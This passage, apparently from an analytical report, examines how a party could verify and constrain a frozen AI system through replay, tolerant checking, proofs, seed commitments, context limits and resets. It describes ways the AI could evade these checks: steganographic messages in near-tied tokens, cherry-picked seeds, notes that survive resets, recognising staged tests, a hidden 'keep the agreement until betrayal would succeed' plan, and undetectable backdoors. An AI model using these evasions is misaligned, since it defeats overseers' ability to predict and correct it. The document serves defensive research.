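| Zhao and colleagues | Deterministic mode of vLLM | up to 74% fewer tokens a second |
| *LLM-42* | Batch-invariant kernels for 11 requests, of which one needs them | 56% fewer tokens a second |
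| Xin and colleagues | Detent | 1.04–1.17 times the time per token |

The Chinese developer DeepSeek built batch-invariant kernels into its V4 models from the start, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports "minimal performance overhead". With well-tuned software, B might lose 4 to 15 per cent of its speed.

B also needs software whose deterministic mode really is deterministic. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared, bit for bit, the scores that models computed for every candidate token under different conditions. With a Llama model, both deterministic modes passed every test, except in one SGLang configuration. With Google's Gemma 3, every configuration failed some comparisons in every category.

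A model writes its answer one token at a time, but a checker can process the finished answer in a single pass, which is several times faster. One of Qin and colleagues' tests compared the scores from these two procedures. For Gemma 3, the scores matched in only 5 of 384 comparisons under one configuration of vLLM's deterministic mode. If B used that configuration, A would have to either check token by token, which is slower, or use the single pass and get many false alarms.

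Vosti, the serving program that Qin and colleagues wrote, gave matching results in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It also has a machine-checked proof that batching and caching cannot change an answer, though the proof assumes that the compiler and the chip work correctly. Qin and colleagues add that a deterministic program can still be wrong. A program that always returned zeros would pass every repeatability test, so A has to compare B's outputs with those of its own trusted copy.

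B may be able to avoid slower kernels. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) ran unmodified serving software and got identical bits whenever the GPU model, software versions, number format, division of work between chips and batch size were the same. The content of the other requests in the batch made no difference. B would therefore only have to record the batch size at each step, and A could fill the other places in its own batch with any text. The exceptions were a few kernels for compressed weights, which add numbers in whatever order the chip's units finish.

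Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has agreements between rival nations in mind and treats rounding errors as useful evidence. If B secretly processed extra requests alongside the declared ones, the batch size would change, and often the rounding would too. But when the software processed more than about 4,000 tokens in one pass, batch size stopped affecting the result, so the rounding would not reveal hidden requests.

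### Exact replay

Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026), in *EigenAI*, describe a commercial service built on exact replay. It works in four steps.

1. The customer signs a request that fixes the model, the software, the type of GPU, the sampling settings and the seed.
2. The operator runs the model and publishes an encrypted record of the request and the output, with a signed statement of their hashes.
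3. For a set period, anyone can challenge the result. A group of independent machines then decrypts the record inside protected hardware and runs the request again.
4. If too few of them get exactly the same bytes, the operator loses a deposit.

In tests on two machines with the same type of GPU, all 10,000 runs matched, and enforcing determinism slowed the model by only 1.8 per cent. When Alves and colleagues compared two different types of GPU, no outputs matched.

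The deposit lets A check only some of B's decisions. If B would gain G by cheating and lose a deposit S if caught, and A checks a share π of decisions, cheating does not pay when

π × S > (1 − π) × G

With the payoffs used earlier, B gains 2 more by betraying the agreement than by keeping it. A deposit of 6 would then deter B if A checked more than a quarter of B's decisions. But if B stood to win the whole data centre, it might not own anything valuable enough to serve as a deposit.

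A successful replay shows that B's output follows from the input B declared, but not that the input was true. B could write a false report that A had attacked, run the inspected network on it honestly, and pass the check. Replay therefore needs a trustworthy record of everything that reached B, including sensor readings and the results of any tools it used. Alves and colleagues list signed logs of outside calls as future work.

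### Reproducing one chip's arithmetic on another

Exact replay is difficult if A doesn't own the same type of chip as B. Badash and colleagues give a sum of four products that comes to 0 on one NVIDIA GPU and 0.0020 on another. They worked out the cause by running carefully chosen numbers through the chips. For instance, they combined tiny numbers with huge ones that should cancel out. Whether the tiny numbers affected the result showed which terms the chip had added together first. NVIDIA's A100 adds the first eight products to its running total and then the next eight, while the newer H100 adds all sixteen at once.

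From these results, Badash and colleagues built Hawkeye, a simulator that does the same arithmetic on an ordinary processor. It matched the GPUs bit for bit on 100,000 random multiplications of small matrices. But it is slow, taking 41 to 53 seconds on a consumer Apple processor to multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices. At that speed, checking a 500-token answer from a model with 8 billion weights would take about 45 minutes. A could run this check on a few important decisions, but not on everything B writes.

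Badash and colleagues left integrating the simulator into a complete model for future work. Cankaya has since done something similar for a model with 4 billion weights, predicting the GPU's result for a pass through all 36 layers without using a GPU. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* instead changes the kernels to use only standard operations that every GPU type rounds the same way. If B agreed to use such kernels, A could check B on whatever GPUs A had.

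### Tolerating small differences

DiFR, the method of Karvonen and colleagues, avoids the need for identical bits. A and B share the sampling seed, so both add the same random noise to each candidate token's score. Any disagreement about which token has the highest total must then come from a difference in the network's own scores. For each token B reports, A calculates

DiFR score = A's highest total − A's total for the token B reported

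Suppose A's totals are 12.40 for "wait", 12.38 for "ask" and 7.10 for "open". The score is 0 if B reported "wait" and 0.02 if it reported "ask", a difference that rounding could explain. If B reported "open", the score is 5.30, which is too large to come from rounding. A averages the scores over many tokens and compares the average with that of honest runs. It also caps very large scores so that one outlier doesn't dominate the average.

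In the tests, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. Within 300 tokens, DiFR could distinguish almost perfectly between the original model and one with weights rounded to 4 bits. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect the subtler rounding of stored intermediate results to 8 bits. Karvonen and colleagues set the threshold so that only 1 per cent of correctly run batches would raise a false alarm.

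The method was less reliable when the honest runs came from several types of GPU, because A then has to tolerate more variation. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a fault that picked at random between the two most likely candidates for one token in 100. The standard DiFR score could not detect this fault in one of the three models when the GPUs were mixed, but a variant that gives more weight to rare large deviations could.

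The method is meant to catch providers that consistently run the wrong model, whereas A fears a single betrayal. An average over thousands of tokens could hide one "open" that should have been "wait", so A should also look at the score of each decisive token. A large score there is strong evidence by itself. If the two options were almost tied, B could choose either and blame rounding, and only an exact replay would show whether rounding was the cause.

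B could also use near-ties to send hidden messages. If about 2 per cent of tokens could plausibly have gone either way, a 1,000-token answer would give B about 20 free choices, enough to tell an accomplice the day and hour of an attack. Cankaya objects to tolerant methods mainly because they can limit such messages but never eliminate them.

Karvonen and colleagues offer a more sensitive version in which B also sends a compressed summary of the network's internal numbers. This version detected 4-bit rounding from just two tokens. But it checks only the calculation inside the network, not whether B picked its tokens honestly, so A would need both versions.

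### Cryptographic proofs

A needs B's weights to replay B's work. If B wants to keep them private, it could instead supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a particular calculation gave a particular result without revealing anything else about the calculation. A can check the proof without repeating the work.

Producing the proof is extremely slow. Karvonen and colleagues collected figures from systems published in 2024 and 2025. One took 2,646 seconds, or 44 minutes, to prove a single token from a model with 7 billion weights. Another, for a model with 13 billion, took 986 seconds to prepare and 803 seconds to prove each pass through the network. At one pass per token, a 2,000-token answer would need about 23 days of preparation and 19 days of proving.

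*IMMACULATE* (2026) reduces the total computation by proving only a random sample of answers. If a provider cheats on 10 per cent of requests and the test detects only 1 per cent of the bad answers, auditing about 3,000 requests still gives a 95 per cent chance of catching the provider, and 3,000 requests is a tiny share of a large service's traffic. But a random sample would almost certainly miss one betrayal among a million decisions, so A should ask for proofs of the decisions that could hurt it. Those proofs would need the least computation if a small gatekeeper network made the decisions and gave one-word answers.

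### Checking the past and predicting the future

Replays and proofs check outputs that B has already produced. If B seized A's machines, a later replay could show what had gone wrong, but it wouldn't get the machines back. If the replay matched B's output, that would mean the inspected network itself chose to attack on the declared input, so either the inspection had missed something or the input was false. A mismatch would mean that some other system had acted.

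Replay can prevent harm when the action can wait. The lock on the connection between the two halves of the building could stay shut until A had re-run B's decision and got the same answer. The delay would be short because, according to Karvonen and colleagues, checking a finished text is three to five times as fast as writing it. The lock doesn't help with actions that B can take without going through it.

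To predict what B will do next month, A needs next month's input. A can run its copy of B on an imaginary power failure and learn exactly how B would respond to that input. A real power failure will bring different sensor readings and messages, and B may respond to them differently. If the gatekeeper read only ten yes-or-no sensors, A could try all 1,024 combinations in advance, but a normal context has far too many possible versions to try them all.

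Determinism still improves A's forecast. Without it, A can predict only the odds of each response, even to a known input, and testing could easily miss a rare one. If B is deterministic and the seed is known, one run shows what B will do on that input.

### When predictability is a weakness

B has a good reason to object to being so predictable. In the game of matching pennies, two players each put down a coin. One player wins 1 from the other if the coins match, and loses 1 if they differ. Suppose B has one guard for two doors and an intruder can try only one of them. If the intruder guesses which door is unguarded with probability p, B's average payoff is

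(1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

B can hold p at one half and average 0 by choosing a door at random with equal odds. An intruder that has B's weights, context and seed can calculate B's choice in advance, and B then loses 1 every time. Even if the intruder guesses correctly only 60 per cent of the time, B loses 0.2 a night on average.

B gained from letting A foresee its cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but here B loses if anyone foresees its choice, and A itself could be the intruder. B can protect itself by generating its random numbers from a secret seed. A would still know from the weights that B is equally likely to guard either door, but not which one it will guard tonight.

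A secret seed creates a new problem for A, because B could choose it dishonestly. Suppose the network gives some harmful output once in 100 runs. By trying 500 seeds, B would almost certainly find one that produces it, and if B then declared that seed, the replay would match. A and B can prevent this by fixing the seed jointly before B acts:

1. B fixes its context for the decision, picks a long secret random number, and sends A a hash of the two together.
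2. A replies with a random number of its own. The program combines the two numbers to make the seed.
3. B runs its network with that seed and acts on the output.
4. The next morning, B reveals its context and its secret number. A checks them against the hash, works out the seed and re-runs the decision.

A cannot recover the secret number from the hash, so it cannot predict the choice. B cannot change its number after seeing A's number, because a different number would give a different hash. The hash must also include the context, because otherwise B could reword its notes until the seed gave the answer it wanted. B also needs a new secret number for every decision, because A could use an old one to predict later choices. The agreement should treat a refusal to reveal as a failed check, because otherwise B would stay silent after a betrayal.

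The drawback is that A is less able to predict B, because A knows only the probabilities until B reveals its number. If the network has a 0.1 per cent chance of choosing a harmful action in each decision, it has a 63 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 decisions, and A cannot tell in advance which decision that will be. If A knew the seed beforehand, it could run each decision as soon as it knew the input and stop the harmful one.

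B should therefore use secret seeds only where an opponent could benefit from guessing its decision, as with the choice of door. It gains nothing from being unpredictable in its decisions about A's machines, so it can make those at temperature zero. Revealing the seeds quickly also shortens the time in which a breach could go unnoticed, but B has to wait until they are no longer useful to an intruder.

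If A is bargaining with B and can run a copy of B as often as it likes, A can offer the copy a thousand different prices and find the lowest one B would accept. Secret random seeds give B little protection, because A can repeat each offer to learn B's odds of accepting it. B would have to limit the questions A can put to the copy, for instance by keeping the copy on a protected machine that answers only questions about the agreement.

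## Restrictions on context and memory

Even with frozen weights and deterministic execution, B's conduct can still change, because it depends on what B reads later. A language model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its context, which is called in-context learning, and experiments suggest that it can pick up a new aim in much the same way.

### Context as a change of weights

For any single query, adding text to a model's context has exactly the same effect as changing some of its weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Learning without training* for the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models. A transformer is a stack of blocks, each with two parts. The first, the attention layer, gathers information from the context and produces a list of numbers for the current token. The second, a small ordinary network, starts by multiplying that list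 by a table of weights, W.

Let u be the attention layer's output for a query without the context, and v its output with the context. The block would give the same result without the context if W changed by

ΔW = W(v − u)uᵀ / |u|²

Here uᵀ is u written as a row, and |u|² is the sum of the squares of its entries, which must not be zero. Multiplying ΔW by u gives W(v − u), exactly what the missing context would have contributed:

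(W + ΔW)u = Wu + W(v − u) = Wv

The change has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. It also has the smallest sum of squared entries of any change to W that produces the required effect.

In a two-by-two example, W is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The attention layer outputs (1, 0) without the context and (1, 1) with it.

1. The difference v − u is (0, 1), and W leaves it unchanged.
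2. Multiplying (0, 1) as a column by (1, 0) as a row gives a table with a 1 in the bottom left corner and zeros elsewhere.
3. |u|² is 1² + 0² = 1, so dividing by it changes nothing.

| | W | ΔW | W + ΔW |
|---|---|---|---|
| First row | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Second row | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Multiplying (1, 0) by the new table gives (1, 1), which is what the original W gives when the context is present.

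A different query needs a different change. Suppose the same context moves a second query's output from (0, 1) to (1, 1). The table worked out for the first query leaves (0, 1) unchanged. A table with a 1 in all four places would work for both queries, but it would turn a third query's (1, 1) into (2, 2). If the context moves that output to (1, 2) instead, no single table fits all three. A therefore can't work out one altered version of B's weights and inspect that instead. Dherin and colleagues did fit a single approximate change to as many as 100 queries at once, and it also worked well on queries outside the set. However, they tested this only in a one-block network trained on a simple mathematical task.

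The hardware never applies the weight change ΔW, so the weights in memory stay the same and every hash of them still matches. The theorem is an identity that holds even for an untrained network, so it doesn't show how much any particular text matters. If a text is irrelevant to the query, v equals u and ΔW is zero.

Tests on small transformers support the idea that the equivalent change resembles learning. When Dherin and colleagues fine-tuned a network on the same examples they had put in its context, the weights moved in a similar direction and the errors fell in a similar way. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the theorem to every token, every block and the normalisation steps of standard transformers, which also require a change to the numbers the network adds after multiplying. Its tests also used small networks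 on simple problems.

Banning training without restricting the context therefore prevents one way of changing B but leaves a similar one available. The adapter of about 20,000 numbers that made a large model broadly misaligned was also a rank-one change, though it was the same for every query. Text may not be able to reproduce that adapter's effect, because it can produce only the changes that the attention layers allow. Experiments are needed to determine how much text can change a model's goals.

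### Goals that change with the context

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7 per cent after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and questions about safety. Grok 4's shifted by 27.2 per cent on political issues after it read texts from the opposing side. The models' tool choices also shifted, in line with their stated beliefs.

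A is more worried about B's goals changing than its opinions. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent keeps its assigned goal under pressure. The agent manages a portfolio of shares for a fictional firm, with a system prompt that tells it, for example, to maximise profit and ignore emissions. News articles and emails from unhappy stakeholders then push it towards the opposing goal without ever telling it to switch. All four models drifted to some degree. The best, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns already in the context.

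That finding led Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) to try a different kind of pressure in *Inherited Goal Drift*. They tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the last two with and without step-by-step reasoning. When the goal was profit, none of these models drifted noticeably over 30 rounds of emails and news, but GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, did.

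Menon and colleagues then gave the newer models the record of one run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and had them manage the portfolio for ten more rounds. The system prompt still stated the original goal. Qwen3 and the non-reasoning version of Gemini continued to drift. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it.

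In a harder version, the instructions were to cut emissions temporarily and then return to maximising profit. GPT-4o-mini ran the temporary phase and the next ten rounds, and then a newer model took over. With a 32-round temporary phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently moved all the money back within ten rounds. Most of the others put new money into profitable shares but failed to sell the old ones. With a 16-round phase, the reasoning version of Gemini also succeeded, and most models drifted less.

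The models' own history could also mislead them. Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profit for 15 rounds, then rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3 and the non-reasoning version of Claude consistently kept pursuing the old goal. The reasoning version of Claude generally switched to the new one, and the GPT and Gemini models reliably switched. If B's owner changed B's instructions but left its history in place, B might follow the new instructions or continue with the old ones.

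A could not screen for this weakness by testing whether a model follows its system prompt over a user's conflicting message. When the two gave opposite goals, Qwen3 followed the system prompt more often than any model except the two from OpenAI, yet it was among the models most prone to inherit drift. The Gemini models usually followed the user, though they had handled the rewritten system prompt well.

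The effect also depends heavily on the task. In a simulated emergency room, where models ranked patients in a queue, nearly all the models recovered after taking over from GPT-4o-mini. Menon and colleagues suspect that ranking patients is simpler than managing a portfolio. They ran each portfolio experiment only ten times and each emergency room experiment only five times, and every choice was between two clear goals. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may resist better.

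"Drift" here means departing from instructions, which does not always make behaviour worse. In the emergency room, the instruction was to put insured patients first, and the pressure was to treat the sickest first. But even a well-meant departure makes B harder for A to predict. B is likely to read the logs of other agents, some of which are weaker and some of which perhaps work for someone who wants conflict. Since GPT-5.1 recovered so consistently, A could reasonably ask B to pass a test in which it takes over from agents that have drifted.

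### Memory that outlasts a reset of instructions

Suppose B's owner changes B's standing instructions for a week and then restores the old ones. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) tested whether an agent's earlier behaviour would return after such a change. The agent ran on GPT-4.1-mini, and its original instructions described it as careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam changed the description to concise and decisive, and let the agent store memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memories. Another model scored how strongly the agent's answers showed the new, decisive style.

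| Instructions | Memories | Score for the new style |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 2.0 |
| Changed | None | 7.0 |
| Changed | Kept | 7.0 |
| Restored | Kept | 5.4 |

The share of the shift that remained after the instructions went back was

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

The scores are averages over only five tasks, such as deciding whether to install a security patch with incomplete information. They come from one family of models, with a single model as judge, and Tallam calls the result a narrow proof of concept. An innocent explanation is also possible, since the memories recorded what users liked and the agent may have been trying to please them.

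A later version of the paper adds a pilot with GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, using ten tasks, each run three times. Tallam dropped the judge and measured how far the meaning of each answer had moved from the original agent's answer. When Tallam restored the instructions but kept the memories, an average of 78 per cent of the distance remained for GPT-4o-mini and 80 per cent for Claude.

This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the memories in the pilot were 50 general technical questions and answers that Tallam had written beforehand. They were the same whatever the agent's instructions had been, so they could hardly have carried forward the influence of the changed instructions. The pilot mainly shows that extra text changes a model's answers, even if the text has nothing to do with the task. Tallam acknowledges that it does not establish memory as the cause, and planned a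 larger study with a condition that both restores the instructions and clears the memory.

Tallam points out that this last condition would give the model the same input, byte for byte, as it had at the start. A and B can use that fact whatever the larger study finds. If B's weights are frozen, restoring its whole context restores its inspected state, but restoring only the instructions may leave much of the change in place.

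### Length limits and resets

The program that assembles B's context can restrict what B reads, and A can verify that program by attestation. B can't be trusted to enforce these restrictions itself. The rules could include a maximum context length, a schedule for clearing B's memory, and a list of sources that B may read.

Microsoft used the simplest of these rules in February 2023, soon after it launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine. In long conversations the chatbot had insulted users, and it had told a reporter that it loved him. Microsoft limited each user to 50 exchanges a day and each conversation to five, after which the user had to start again with an empty context. The company explained that very long sessions could confuse the model. It began to relax the limit within days.

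OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Some systems clear part of the context instead of ending the conversation. Anthropic meant to do this in March 2026, when it changed Claude Code to discard old reasoning from idle sessions. Other systems start every session with an empty memory, as in the audit protocol that Schnabl and colleagues designed.

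A length limit gives pressure less time to build up, which should help if longer records cause more drift, as they did in the portfolio test. But a message as short as "A has attacked" may make B retaliate at once if B believes it. A realistic limit also leaves too many possible contexts for A to test them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>50</sup> possible contexts of ten tokens.

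Resets handle slow change better. At fixed intervals, the program discards everything B has read and written since the inspection and restores the original instructions and memory. If this happens every hour, A has to predict how B will respond to an hour of input rather than a month of it, and can concentrate its tests on contexts that short.

B could still break its promise within the hour. The same false report might arrive again after the reset and have the same effect. A cleverer B could leave itself notes where the reset doesn't reach, perhaps in a file name or in a message that a customer will send back. How well a reset works therefore depends on how well the operator controls what B reads afterwards. Forgetting also has a substantial drawback, since agents rely on memory to do long tasks well.

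### Approved inputs and reviewed memory

The program could keep such notes out by accepting only certain types of input. It might pass temperatures, power readings and alarms to B in a fixed format, each with a digital signature from the sensor that produced it, and reject everything else. With 20 sensors that each report one of 16 levels, there are about 10<sup>24</sup> possible combinations of readings, far too many to test. But an argument for war is still much harder to fit into a temperature reading than into an email.

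A signature proves which sensor sent a reading but not that the reading is true, since anyone who can reach the sensor can hold a heater next to it. The format also has to cover what B will need to know. If the list has no entry for a flood, B may keep running machines that are standing in water. An agreement could allow free text in an emergency if both A and B sign it, though A could again hold out for payment.

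Most agents need a memory that grows, so the parties may prefer to review what goes into it. In *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a design in which the agent cannot write to its own memory directly. A separate software layer compares each proposed memory with a set of protected facts and rejects any that contradict them. When the agent looks something up, the same layer checks who wrote the record, whether the agent has permission to read it, and whether it is out of date.

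The design also addresses errors introduced by summarizing. Agents often save space by rewriting old memories in fewer words, and each rewrite can distort them. Lam and colleagues give the example of a note that a user likes mildly spicy food, which becomes "likes spicy food" and finally a note that the user loves very spicy food. In B's memory, a note that A's guard was offline for ten minutes could become a belief that A leaves its machines unguarded. To prevent this, the software keeps a copy of the original observations in a log that it can add to but not edit, and periodically corrects the working memory against the log.

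Lam and colleagues show that this limits how far the memory can stray. If each rewriting adds an error of at most e, then

largest error after T rewritings, without corrections = T × e

largest error with a correction every N rewritings = N × e, plus whatever the correction misses

If each rewriting can add an error of 0.1 per cent, 1,000 rewritings could add up to an error of 100 per cent, but a correction after every 20 would hold it to about 2 per cent. The calculation assumes that the corrections work, and Lam and colleagues present the design as an untested concept. They expect the checks to slow the agent down and sometimes to reject accurate new information, such as a user's change of address, because it conflicts with an older record.

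For A, the bigger gap is that a memory can be true, consistent and properly signed, and still be dangerous. For example, a note that A's guard is thinnest on Sundays contradicts nothing. Tallam observes that reviewers can read what an agent has stored without knowing how strongly it will affect later decisions. Because A has a copy of B, it can also test a new memory before approving it, by loading B's whole memory, including the new entry, into the copy and rerunning its tests. Testing the whole memory matters because notes that are harmless individually may together give B a reason to attack.

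Even if A reviews nothing in advance, a log that nobody can edit would record the inputs A needs to replay B's decisions.

### Consulting a fresh copy

Resets and reviews become difficult when something important really has changed. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) consider this problem over very long periods in *AGI and Lock-in*. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as a human) would make it possible to build institutions that pursue the same goals for millions of years. They claim only that this is feasible, not that it is likely or desirable, and they assume that people will have enough time to learn to build AIs that share an institution's goals.

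The argument starts with error correction. If a computer has a 1 per cent chance of corrupting each bit it stores, keeping three copies and taking the majority reduces the chance of an error to about 0.03 per cent, and keeping five reduces it to about 0.001 per cent. An institution can thus preserve a description of its goals, or an entire AI, almost perfectly.

But error correction protects only against mistakes in storing data and running programs. An AI that acts in the world has to learn new facts and methods, and this learning could shift its goals even if the computer made no mistakes. If the goals sat in a separate file that learning never changed, preserving the file would be enough. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that AIs will necessarily be built this way, because human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought.

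The proposed remedy is to shift power from systems that have learned a great deal to systems that have hardly changed. For routine work, the institution can frequently reset its AIs to a thoroughly tested state. If a task takes too long for that, AIs with less exposure to it can supervise the one doing the work and block anything catastrophic. When a new kind of decision comes up, the institution can start a fresh copy of the original AI and ask what it would do.

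This suits B well, because its weights are frozen and a fresh copy is exactly the system that A inspected. Suppose that after a month of work, B concludes that a power failure entitles it to use A's half of the building. Before the connection opens, the program could start a copy of B with its original context and ask whether the copy agrees. That context would contain none of the month's arguments, grievances or imperfect summaries.

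The copy would also know nothing about the power failure, so somebody would have to tell it what has changed. This is the main difficulty with the proposal. If the world has changed a lot, the copy may have to learn so much that it drifts too, and the choice of what to include in even a short briefing can determine its answer. For example, B could describe the failure so that seizing A's machines sounds like a rescue, while A could leave out that B's customers were in danger.

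Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting many copies and giving each the evidence in a different order or summarized differently. The copies could advise on how to brief other copies and then compare their conclusions. If their answers depend on the order of the arguments, or on something else they agree should not matter, that is a sign of drift. Another sign is a less-informed copy hearing a fair summary of a better-informed copy's reasoning and being confident that the reasoning breaks a rule that was never meant to be broken. This test needs either a strict standard for what counts as a fair summary or a very high bar for objections, because leaving out one crucial fact can make a good decision sound terrible.

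Voting among the copies of B helps less than voting among stored bits, because the calculation for bits assumes that errors are independent, and the copies share the same weights. A forged sensor log that fools one copy would probably fool them all. Giving the copies different briefings can remove errors that depend on wording, but each briefing still has to draw on records that both parties trust.

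When the copies can't agree, the institution can choose an option that is clearly not catastrophic, even if it isn't the best, and keep its AIs away from the inputs that caused the disagreement. For A and B, the obvious choice would be to leave the connection shut. A very cautious institution could also stop its AIs from studying philosophy or developing new technology, so that they never met questions that the original goals did not settle. Given all these options, Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. But they are writing about an institution that dominates everyone else and can tolerate being slow and inefficient. A and B have to keep up with their competitors, and may have only minutes to decide during a power failure.

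The same methods would also block changes that come from learning more and thinking harder, and Finnveden and colleagues hope many institutions would welcome such changes. They add that frequent resets, and some of the tests, would raise severe ethical problems if anyone used them on human minds. AIs might have interests that count morally, in which case an institution that relied on resets could do great harm. But what harms an AI may be very different from what harms a person, and it might be possible to design AIs that resets do not harm. B's consent might not settle the matter, because the B that agreed to the resets would not yet have the memories that a later B would lose.

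## Conditional plans, copies and successors that a freeze does not reach

All the mechanisms so far keep B as A found it, which doesn't help if B was already treacherous. Suppose that when A inspects B, B's weights contain the rule "keep the agreement until breaking it would succeed", and A's tests miss it. For eleven months the hashes match, the resets work and every replay reproduces the original output. Then A moves its last guards to other work, B's sensors register the change, and B seizes the machines. When A replays that decision, the output still matches, because the network A inspected made the decision.

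One answer is that the inspection failed. The freeze guaranteed that B would not change, and B didn't. A's copy of the weights contained the rule from the first day, so no improvement to the freeze would have helped A find it.

But A wanted B unchanged only so that it could predict B's conduct. In that sense the freeze failed too, because it can only preserve whatever accuracy the inspection had. If A is 85 per cent sure after the inspection that B has no such plan, even a perfect freeze leaves the chance that B acts as A expects at about 0.85. That is more than enough when betrayal would do A little harm, but not when A could lose the whole data centre, which required a chance of about 0.91 with the payoffs used earlier. The freeze also protects the plan, because B's owner can no longer train the plan away, even by accident.

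A still gains something from the freeze, because B can't refine its plan and A can keep studying its copy with any better tools that appear during the agreement. If A finds the rule in the sixth month, the finding still applies to the running B, and A can put its guards back.

### Why testing cannot rule out a plan

Offering B chances to betray A, and seeing whether it takes them, can test for the rule on only a tiny fraction of B's possible inputs. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive 100,000<sup>1,000</sup>, or 10<sup>5,000</sup>, different inputs of 1,000 tokens. A computer that had tried a billion inputs a second since the Big Bang would have tried about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup>.

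Testing a sample of inputs, rather than every one, works well for finding ordinary software faults. If B behaves well in 3,000 situations drawn at random from those it will meet, A can be 95 per cent confident that B misbehaves in fewer than one in 1,000. But if B is waiting for a chance to defect, it will misbehave only when it expects to succeed, which may happen just once during the agreement. A can't expect to find that moment by random sampling, so it has to stage one that B mistakes for real.

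Recent models are fairly good at telling tests from ordinary use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to sort records of the two. Given one of each, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like about 76 per cent of the time and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, about 89 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones tested. These figures measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it considers the question unprompted or acts on the answer. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six models it examined distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones internally.

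A also can't count on B to mention its suspicions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites the UK AI Security Institute's comparison of two versions of Claude. When the institute asked after the interaction, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5 per cent of the time and the later Opus 4.6 did so 45.5 per cent of the time. Yet the rate at which the model raised the subject unprompted fell from 11.0 to 2.3 per cent.

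A has an advantage over most testers because its copy of a deterministic B responds to any given context just as B would, even if both suspect a test. The copy can detect a test only from differences between the staged context and the real one. A can reduce those differences by making its tests realistic and by making real situations look like tests.

Suppose A stages 99 false opportunities for every real one. If B cannot tell them apart, it should put the chance that any given opportunity is real at 1 per cent. With the earlier payoffs, B gains 2 from a successful betrayal and loses 2 if it is exposed, because the deal collapses. B should therefore betray A only if the opportunity is more likely real than not, and at 1 per cent it should keep its word. But if B notices a detail that is 100 times as common in real opportunities as in staged ones, the chance rises to just over 50 per cent,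 which is enough to favour betrayal. If the prize were larger, B would be willing to act on weaker evidence.

### What the mathematics forbids

Instead of testing B, A might hope to prove from B's weights that no input leads to betrayal. Several theorems limit such proofs, though each rules out less than people sometimes suppose.

The most general is Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of what a program does, such as "never betrays A", that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has such a property. The reason is that for any program P, someone can write a second program that runs P in isolation and then betrays A if P finishes. A procedure that could always determine whether the second program betrays A could also determine whether P finishes, and Alan Turing had proved in 1936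 that no procedure can do that for every P.

The theorem doesn't rule out verifying particular programs, and some are easy to verify, such as Tennenholtz's one-line program, which cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. The theorem also doesn't apply to a network with fixed weights and a limited context that gives a single answer, because A could in principle try all 10<sup>5,000</sup> inputs. The theorem matters more when B is an agent that can write and run its own programs and store unlimited data.

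For a single pass through a network, the obstacle is time. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues studied networks made of a common type of unit, which passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. They proved that deciding whether some input within given limits produces an output within given limits is NP-complete. A solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but most computer scientists believe that no method can find one quickly in every case.

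Anyone who knows an input that makes B betray A can demonstrate it in one run, but an innocent B may have no short proof that no such input exists. The result describes the worst case, however, and many networks are easier to check. Katz and colleagues also built a tool that proved properties of networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 300 of these units. Such tools might be able to verify a small gatekeeper network that A and B designed to be checked, even though they could not verify B as a whole.

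A dishonest trainer can create hard cases deliberately. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The company returns an accurate program with a backdoor, then secretly sells customers instructions for changing the last digits of the amount they request so that the program always approves the loan. They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient procedure can distinguish the program from an honestly trained one, and they give two kinds of construction for such backdoors.

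One type of backdoor uses digital signatures and can be added to any classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. The altered program behaves normally unless its input carries a valid signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. Someone who can only feed inputs to the program will not find any input on which it differs from the original, and seeing some signed inputs doesn't help them make new ones. This guarantee doesn't cover someone who can read the weights, because they might notice the part that checks signatures.

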